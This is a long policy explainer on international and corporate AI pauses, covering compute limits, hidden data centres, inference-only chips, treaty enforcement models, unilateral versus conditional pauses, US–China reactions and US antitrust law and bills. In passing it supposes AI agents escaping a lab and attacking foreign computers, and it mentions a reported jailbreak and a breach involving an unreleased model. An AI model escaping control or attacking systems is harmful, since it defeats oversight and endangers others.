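MIRI's proposed treaty would ban unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips. A group of 16 would take about five years to reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cheat with 1,000 chips could break that limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss the site. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP with the same chips would take eight years. A strict limit is therefore much easier to break in secret than a looser one, though it gives more protection if everyone obeys it.

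Electricity records alone would not identify a hidden AI data center, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, as do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. Sales records are more useful. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

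William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replies that cheating on a scale that matters would be very conspicuous. He estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train, and he says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. This is good reason to doubt that anyone could hide a run larger than Astra's, but it is less reassuring about efficient developers, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP. On the table's assumptions, 10,000 hidden chips could do that much computation in under ten months, although a cheat would also need computing power for the experiments that precede a successful run.

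Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't need to wait for better technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and the inspectors could use AI to search the logs. Choussat and Khoja accept that this would expose trade secrets, but argue that spies can steal most of them anyway.

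Inspectors who could question staff would probably notice a forbidden run at a company they were watching. It is less clear that either government would let them in. Even if a rival might steal a government's secrets anyway, letting the rival's inspectors read them every day would make them less valuable, and both governments would want to exclude their military projects. Inspectors at known companies also couldn't see a secret laboratory elsewhere, so Choussat and Khoja would use chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to look for one.

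### Better algorithms make cheating easier

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train in a reasonable time. At the slow rate, after about 25 months it would take fewer than 10,000, roughly the number at which satellites start to miss sites. At the fast rate, this would happen in less than seven months. New methods of training one model across many small sites could make the chips even harder to find.

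Lowering the limit to keep up would mean the agency had to inspect more sites, including smaller ones. Barnett thinks any pause of more than a few months would probably also need limits on research, like those in MIRI's draft. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work, and there are so few leading experts that it would be hard to recruit a team secretly. This protection would weaken if AI could do the research itself, because a government could then get new algorithms from a model it already had, without recruiting well-known scientists.

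Developers can also improve an existing model's performance without training it further. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a 10²⁵ FLOP limit may reach frontier performance if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts or works with other software. Barnett replies that if this takes a lot of computing, it may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch. But inspectors would then have to monitor how people used models as well as how developers trained them, and developers could no longer assume that running models for customers was always harmless.

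### Keeping a known distance from danger

The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. This interval, called breakout time, was meant to give other governments time to respond if Iran cheated. An AI agreement could similarly set its limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two or three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. Aiming for three years would leave a margin in case the actual time turned out to be only one.

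The agency could lengthen the interval by allowing fewer chips or less capable models. It might decide, for example, that a stronger model with a given number of chips was as close to danger as a weaker model with twice as many. If someone published a much better algorithm, the agency would lower one of the limits to restore the interval.

Someone would still have to estimate the breakout time, which is much harder for AI than for uranium because a better model can help build its successor, while enriching one kilogram of uranium does not speed up the next. If the technology is already less than two years from danger, the agency might have to order developers to destroy their best models, but this would not eliminate hidden copies or models that the public has already downloaded.

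The interval also shrinks as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with two countries, one of them six months behind the other. When both pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. If its computing power doubles every six months, after two years it would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, deterring the follower takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months in this example, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

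Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, cooperation is more valuable and lasts 25.5 months. These durations come from a scenario with assumed values, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that countries that agree to keep a fixed breakout time would need to add inspectors or remove chips every year.

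### Making chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would run existing models efficiently but lack operations needed for practical training. Some could accept only approved models. The most restrictive kind would have a single model's weights built permanently into its circuits.

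Three of the researchers, writing in Mint, say that such single-model chips already exist. Few companies want them now because a better model soon makes them obsolete, but a long pause would remove that drawback. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived, perhaps keeping some in internationally run "scientific preserves" for research that everyone could inspect. The researchers think the pause could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

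The plan relies on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. A government that wanted to build training chips in secret would have to replace these suppliers and several others. The plan also has an advantage over inspecting software, because converting an inference-only chip for training is much harder than lying about what an ordinary chip is doing.

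The pause would also make a burst of progress afterwards less likely, because developers would have fewer unused training chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which an early pause reduces the total risk even if unused chips pile up, because developers afterwards spend less time at dangerous stages. Such a pause could instead increase the total risk if risk grew more than proportionally with the speed of progress.

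The beginning would be the hardest period, when almost all chips could still be used for training. Governments would need a fairly complete count of these chips and a way to check how they were used. Fithian told Nautilus that many of the verification tools were still in development. He thinks imperfect tools would do for the time being because anyone cheating would need so many chips. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and another of the researchers, says that inference-only chips would prevent an AI from training its successor but not from inventing better algorithms, which someone could then use on a smaller number of hidden training chips.

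The researchers acknowledge that developers of existing models could become protected monopolists, and that leaders in Washington and Beijing might lose patience. They studied only a case in which each government wants to pause if it can verify that the other has paused, so their work doesn't cover a government that would rather race.

### Catching a cheat in time

In *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model how such governments might behave. First, each of two states chooses how much more to oversee its own AI industry than it would for domestic reasons alone. Then, in each period until someone develops AGI, each state decides whether to keep to the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

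A government needs domestic oversight to show other states that its companies are complying. If the US government has no register of large computing clusters, it cannot assure China that no American company is using one for a forbidden run. Sytsma and Moon therefore treat registers, licences, audits and incident reports as part of national security. Whether restraint is possible depends on the state with more to lose from openness, so its rival might benefit from helping to pay for its inspectors. Even when both states would prefer restraint, one may refuse to open up because it doubts that the other will.

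Fear of a catastrophe discourages some cheating, since a state may suffer from the disaster it causes. That fear does less to deter a state that cheats to get AGI first, so the other side needs to detect the cheating and punish it. The other side could punish it by resuming its own training, stopping chip exports or imposing sanctions. Choussat and Khoja also mention cyberattacks on a rival's training runs, which could delay a cheating state but might start a wider conflict.

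Sytsma and Moon found that these punishments become less effective when AGI seems near, because little time remains to apply them. To illustrate with numbers that are not RAND's, if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each period, the expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 periods. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected wait falls to two periods.

Suppose a state gains 5 by cheating and loses 1 to punishment in each period until AGI arrives. If inspectors catch it immediately, it can expect to lose a total of 20 when AGI is distant and 2 when AGI is near. Even immediate detection therefore deters cheating only when AGI is distant.

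Slow inspections make the problem worse. Suppose detection takes three periods. When AGI is distant, there is an 86% chance that it has not arrived by the time cheating is detected, and the expected punishment is still about 17. When AGI is near, that chance is 12.5% and the expected punishment is 0.25. To deter cheating in the near case, the punishment would have to exceed 20 per period, compared with 2.5 if inspectors caught the cheat at once. An agreement made close to AGI therefore needs fast detection even more than harsh penalties, and a treaty that allows months of consultation before any response would deter very little.

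Sytsma and Moon suggest penalties that last beyond the arrival of AGI. For example, two governments could agree to share the income from AGI and deny a proven cheat its share. But a state that won the race by cheating might be powerful enough to ignore the agreement. Sytsma and Moon recommend setting up such arrangements early, while there is still time for ordinary punishments to back them up.

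## Should one developer or country pause first, or only promise to pause if others do?

As of late 2026, rival developers had no reliable way to check each other's training runs, so a promise to pause once rivals verifiably pause might not take effect for years. A developer that fears its own technology can make that promise and keep training in the meantime, or it can pause now in the hope that others will follow and risk falling behind if they don't.

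Campaigners had mostly asked for joint action. In March 2026 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that almost nobody wanted a unilateral pause, and promised to criticise anyone who did. He quoted the campaign group PauseAI, which mainly wanted a treaty that China would also sign. He also quoted David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, who wanted company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. By the autumn Alexander thought more people were demanding unilateral action, and he argued against them in *Against SURA*.

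### What Alexander opposed

SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition, which has three parts. Companies that take seriously the problem of making AI do what people intend (the "alignment-pilled") must stop even if the race continues without them. Employees who share the concern, including those who work on safety, should quit. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to carry on.

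Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and groups everything else under Plan C. Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, safety-minded companies first get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. They use the pause to make one system as safe as possible, then release it just before less careful companies catch up.

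Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, and he doesn't want to ruin Plan C by trying it. He argues that if the safety-minded companies stop today, they will have no lead to use when it matters most. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply to Buterin in which he restated his preferences. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, though he accepted that they might fail to arrange it. Alexander therefore favours conditional commitments, and he disagrees with his critics about what a company should do while nobody else has agreed to one.

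The answer depends heavily on how well Plan C would work. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Alexander gave a really good version of the plan a 90% or higher chance of success, and put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is very unsure, but sees several ways the chance of disaster might exceed 90%.

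### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause, and had admitted this late in his essay. In Irving's version, a leading lab pauses its frontier training runs and restarts them if no one else pauses. Its capabilities researchers move to safety work and products, so nobody has to resign. The lab can begin with its own definition of a pause and strengthen it later with other companies and countries, whereas a joint pause would need an agreed definition before it could begin.

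Irving disputes that a conditional promise is easier to ask of a company than pausing first, even though the company gives up nothing unless its rivals stop too. Suppose company A has promised to stop once B and C do. B announces a halt but continues with "small experiments", and C says its next training run is not due for months. A's managers have to decide whether the condition has been met, and guess how B and C will react to their decision. Irving thinks companies tend not to act on evidence like this.

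His own plan doesn't avoid the difficulty entirely, because the lab must eventually decide whether anyone has followed. But by then it has paused for some months, whereas under a conditional promise, unclear evidence leaves everyone training. The lab could make the later decision easier by announcing at the start what would count as following, for example a named rival admitting the same inspectors.

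Mowshowitz agreed with more of Alexander's essay than his tone suggested. He accepted that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in the fallback. He called this Alexander's strongest point. He also conceded that Plan C would suffer if every safety-minded company and employee did what SURA asks. But he doubted that a few resignations or one company pausing would do as much damage, and he expected reasonable versions of these actions to help even Plan C.

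He also thinks people obviously help the campaign for a global pause when they leave a major lab and raise the alarm. There is some evidence for this. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, observed in September that worries about AI safety had gone mainstream after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. But the Hugging Face attack had also happened that summer, so Coxon's resignation doesn't fully explain the shift. One person's resignation is also weak evidence of what a rival company would do if Anthropic stopped training.

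Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else would build it anyway" isn't one. He allows that weighing the costs and benefits might sometimes justify continuing. A promise to pause if others do cannot satisfy this objection, because the company keeps building while it waits.

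Buterin objects that Plan C works equally well for anyone who believes they are the good side. He draws on Alexander's own earlier argument that people should prefer methods that favour whoever is right, such as honest debate, over methods that favour whoever is stronger, such as violence. If two companies or countries each consider themselves the responsible one, both will speed up, and each will see the other's progress as a reason to go faster. Buterin thinks Plan C is gentler in tone than openly nationalist calls to win the race but has much the same effect in practice.

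### Stopping first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a whole country should pause first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

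Anthropic's leaders doubt that going first would achieve much. Favaro and Clark argued in June that one lab's pause would mainly change who leads. In November Amodei called pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz reads that last point as being about Anthropic or the United States stopping without China, and thinks the American lead is large enough to make that risk manageable.

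Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety will take. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, even a company that used its whole lead for safety work under Plan C would run out of time.

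Some leaders have said they would join a universal pause. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He answered "I think so", but added that the coordination would be hard, according to the transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*. Such answers don't commit the speaker to anything, and Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, made the same complaint about Anthropic's June statement. One of the better reasons for pausing first is that a company that had already stopped would be much harder to accuse of empty talk.

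### When does pausing first pay?

Let *V* be the value to a developer of a joint pause, compared with a continued race, and let *C* be the cost of the position it loses by stopping alone. If stopping first raises the chance of a joint pause by *p*, it pays when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose *V* is 100. For each month it pauses, the developer loses 1 point while it is still ahead and 4 points once its nearest rival has overtaken it. The rival keeps working and closes the gap by one month every month. In the last column, the developer regains half a point a month by moving staff to safety work and products.

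| Pause | Nearest rival | Cost | *p* must exceed | With redeployed staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months behind | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 6 months | 7 months behind | 6 | 6% | 3% |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 18 | 18% | 15% |
| 24 months | 2 months behind | 90 | 90% | 78% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Alexander and Irving can both be right about the pause each has in mind. A company that stops for two years whatever its rivals do needs to be almost certain that they will follow. If it stops for a fixed six months and has a comfortable lead, a modest chance that they will follow may be enough. With a short lead, the loss from the same six-month pause is three times as large.

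These figures slightly understate the case for pausing first, because they count the full loss from pausing even if rivals join early and the developer stops falling behind. But a very short pause would probably also lower *p*. Two months may not be long enough for a rival's board to respond, let alone a foreign government, and a rival that knows the end date can wait.

Redeploying staff helps most when a developer gives up little by pausing. Anthropic redeployed some staff during its six-week delay to pretraining. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Lifland's group estimates that the delay by itself pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A delay that short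 is worthwhile only for the safety work done in the meantime or its effect on other companies.

The chance *p* also has to be compared with the chance that a conditional promise would bring rivals in. Suppose the promise has a 4% chance and no downside, while pausing first has a 12% chance. Pausing first then adds only 8 percentage points. In the table, that would justify a six-month pause for a developer seven months ahead, but not for one two months ahead. If Irving is right that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence, the promise has less than a 4% chance and the case for pausing first is stronger.

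Nobody has measured *p*. OpenAI paused after security failures, and Amodei said Anthropic was delaying its training run to strengthen the model's safeguards. Neither company set a deadline after which it would resume if rivals had not joined. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, a much smaller step than delaying a training run of their own.

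After Anthropic committed in September to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same commitment. This is encouraging evidence that one company's example can influence another, but the step was less demanding than a pause because neither company had to stop training a model. Mowshowitz thinks both commitments were excellent, but reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

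The value of a joint pause is just as uncertain. If a well-run Plan C would end in disaster 10% of the time, a joint pause can remove at most 10 percentage points of risk. If the chance of disaster is 90%, a joint pause might remove nine times as much risk, and a developer would need only a ninth of the chance of success to justify pausing first. Alexander and his critics could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on everything else in the calculation.

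The last unknown is how quickly rivals would catch up. They may slow down when the leader pauses, because it would stop producing new work for them to copy. The best estimates of how quickly rivals catch up are for countries.

### A whole country has more of a lead to spend

Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest competitors, so if one paused, the other could probably catch up soon. Chinese developers could also keep learning from the company that continued working. They would have far less to learn from if all US developers paused.

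ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones, based on public releases. It would add about two months to that gap because American companies often hold back their best models for a while.

The top American labs also have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers also gain from waiting in other ways, such as buying training data for less a few months after American labs paid full price.

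ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

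This supports a national slowdown better than a complete stop. Chinese companies would still have their own chips and researchers, and could eventually overtake a country that had stopped work entirely. Stronger defences against distillation would slow them, but those defences may already have reduced how much a pause would set them back. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

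A government can also do things that no company can, provided it wants a pause. It can stop all its developers on the same day, so that none of them loses ground to a domestic rival, and it can offer another government concessions on trade or chips.

### How Washington and Beijing responded

Amodei published his first pacing essay on Saturday 12 September 2026. The next day President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). On Monday he described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,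 warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also responded on Monday. He said that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. He was objecting to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and to Amodei's call for continued limits on chip sales.

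Chinese officials also have fears about AI. That same weekend Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Like Bessent, he worried mostly about AI in foreign hands. A government that thinks this way may support strict limits on its rival's models and still see no reason to slow work on its own.

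Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated industry-wide measures similar to his embedded evaluators. The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* criticized the leaders for mainly discussing trade and resources and achieving little of substance on AI.

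That is somewhat harsh, since a hotline could be valuable if AI agents escaped from a lab in one country and attacked computers in the other. It could also give officials practice in sharing information they would rather keep to themselves. But it doesn't limit anyone's training or let either government check whether the other has paused. In November, Nautilus reported that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

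### Why an offer from the leader can look like a trap

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times editorial accused him of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) lists the measures the Global Times objected to: bans on selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, action against distillation, and tighter security to prevent model theft.

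The newspaper had some basis for this, because Amodei's plan does combine coordination with China and continued export controls. He may sincerely believe that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but that wouldn't make the offer any better for China. If both countries stopped training when the United States was seven months ahead, and American companies but not Chinese ones could keep buying advanced chips during the pause, the gap would be wider when training resumed. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by KPBS, said the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

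Americans have the same suspicion in reverse. Gordon Goldstein argued in June that China was interested in safeguards largely because they might reduce the American advantage (*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The United States likewise discounted Soviet offers to stop nuclear testing when the Soviets had just finished a series of tests.

Whether a developer or country that is behind gains from a pause depends on what it expects to happen without one. Alexander argued in March that China had more reason to pause than the United States because China was losing. This is true if China expects to stay behind or fall further back. But Goldstein thinks China is determined to eliminate the American advantage in computing power, and a country that expects to catch up would lose by stopping early.

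A leader that pauses first partly answers the charge that its proposal is a trap, because it gives up some of its lead while its rival continues. It would be unlikely to do that if it only wanted to preserve its lead. This is the best argument for Lifland's sequence. But his fallback makes the pause less convincing, because Chinese negotiators would know that the United States planned to slow China down if they refused its terms.

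The United States could make its intentions clearer by limiting how many new chips its own companies install during the pause, or by offering to ease some export controls once inspectors confirm that Chinese developers have stopped too. Easing export controls would be worth more to Beijing, but Amodei wants to keep those controls. Anthropic could not make that offer itself, however long it delayed its own training runs.

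## Can companies and governments lawfully bind themselves to an automatic pause?

A developer that decides on its own to stop training does not break US competition law. If it agrees with its rivals to stop, it may break that law, even if their aim is to prevent a disaster. A statute requiring the pause would solve that problem, but a later government could repeal it or fail to enforce it.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

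The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They usually decide case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Price-fixing is one of these, and so is limiting output, because companies that all produce less can usually charge more.

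A joint pause looks much like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Lawyers at Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement if a court decides that the agreement's only purpose is to restrict production.

Courts have made exceptions to the rule that agreements between competitors to limit output are automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court weighed the NCAA's justifications for limiting output because a sports league cannot exist unless rivals agree on some rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would struggle to use this exception, since each can build a model without the others. They might do better by arguing that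 judges have little experience with safety pauses, which is another reason courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement automatically.

Even under the rule of reason, developers would have to persuade the court that safety counts as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended the ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the Court would not let engineers exempt their own industry by agreement.

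Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who bought nothing from the developers. But people who cross a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either, so a court might see only a difference of degree.

### The safest designs bind the least

Felstead ranks the versions of coordinated pausing by antitrust risk.

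| Design | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | The developers have no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | One developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers sign a contract with each other | High | They directly promise to limit output |
| The law requires the pause | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

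Firm commitments, notices to other developers, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but they also help prove that the developers had an agreement and what its terms were. Holland & Knight's lawyers suggest that a court would look more favorably on developers that invested jointly in safety research and set their timelines independently. That arrangement is legally safer because it includes no promise to pause.

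A public reciprocal pledge is harder to classify. Competitors may lawfully watch and react to each other, so if A says it will pause when B does, and B then pauses for its own reasons, they may have no agreement. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose managers had signaled on a public call with investors that it would stop a price war if its only rival did too. Anthropic's June statement was about safety and named no rival, so it carries much less risk. A pledge that named B and C and set dates would be more useful to them, but would look more like an invitation to collude.

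OpenAI's old charter clause has a similar problem. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but presumably could not assist a rival without the rival's consent. Keeping the promise to do both might therefore create an illegal agreement.

A sympathetic administration could not remove the legal risk, because state attorneys general and private companies can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Felstead thinks much safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models, would probably survive a challenge. But a company's lawyers may still advise against a pause to avoid years of litigation.

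### How the law could allow a joint pause

The Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they would judge safety pauses case by case. Until December 2024 they had guidelines on collaboration between competitors that presumed some projects lawful, for example if the participants held no more than 20% of the market. A pause that included most leading developers would have far exceeded that limit. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may not be sympathetic. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, published in the newsletter AI Central, he has called the labs' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors.

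Developers could also describe a proposed pause to the Justice Department and request a business review letter explaining how the department would probably respond. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 partly protects competitors that do research together under a contract. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their joint work, and the participants can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific risk and are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

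Congress could instead pass a new exemption. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar law for frontier model risks. The draft protects the exchange of "information or assistance". That would clearly let A warn B that a model had failed a test, and each could then decide separately what to do, but it is less clear that they could agree to stop.

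In his September essay, Amodei suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. A waiver would help developers that already want to pause together, but a law requiring the pause would also bind those that don't. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. An American exemption would also not protect them in the European Union, whose treaties specifically prohibit agreements that limit "technical development".

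### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) compares three proposals that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The table also includes a fourth, which would give powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

| Proposal | Stage in early December | How it could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce could block a release or order an emergency halt |
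| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | A developer would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, under revision | Commerce could suspend development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July, in committee | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |

None of the four proposals appears to contain an automatic trigger for stopping training. The MONITOR Act comes closest because an advanced model would stay unreleased unless someone approved it, but this would not pause training.

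The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models, create a trigger. The center could require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these powers would not start for 18 months. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but only for what the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls a "serious and immediate danger".

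Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would decide whether to start a pause, but the pause would end automatically. An independent evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the secretary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The secretary could then issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days, or a final one, which would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. These rules would protect developers from an indefinite pause, but they could also let a pause lapse because the secretary was busy or reluctant to act.

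The July version also covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, that would leave out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Officials could have raised the threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) contains one automatic rule, which would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The fine would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years.

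A bill's definitions can easily exclude the event that inspired it, as the Kill Switch Act shows. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

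Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor would be automatic, but Congress would first have to enact it. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would still be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump might veto such a bill, since he has resisted measures that might slow the industry, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

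### What a president can already do

The US government took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 without needing a new law. According to Mowshowitz, officials telephoned Amodei about the reported jailbreak, and he tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. The White House then imposed export controls at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic's staff did not meet the administration until Monday.

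A president can use export controls to quickly stop people from using a model, if the developer obeys. If the United States and China agreed on a pause, the same controls might let the United States begin enforcing parts of it before Congress acted. But export controls are meant to regulate what reaches foreigners, so it is less clear that they could stop a company from training a model on its own computers in the United States.

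The June order also differed from an advance commitment because nobody had announced its trigger beforehand. Anthropic therefore could not have prepared for the order, and no rival could have planned its own restraint around it. Mowshowitz reports that two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could easily find the same security flaws, but they stayed available.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made such an order harder to issue. It would have required the government to identify an imminent catastrophic risk and, if Anthropic requested a hearing, to justify the order there. It would also have barred other federal officials from using a different law to restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

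### Who could make a company keep its promise?

A pledge on a company's website is rarely a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. A rival that paused because it relied on the pledge might have a claim, but only if the promise was definite, unlike "we expect that we would".

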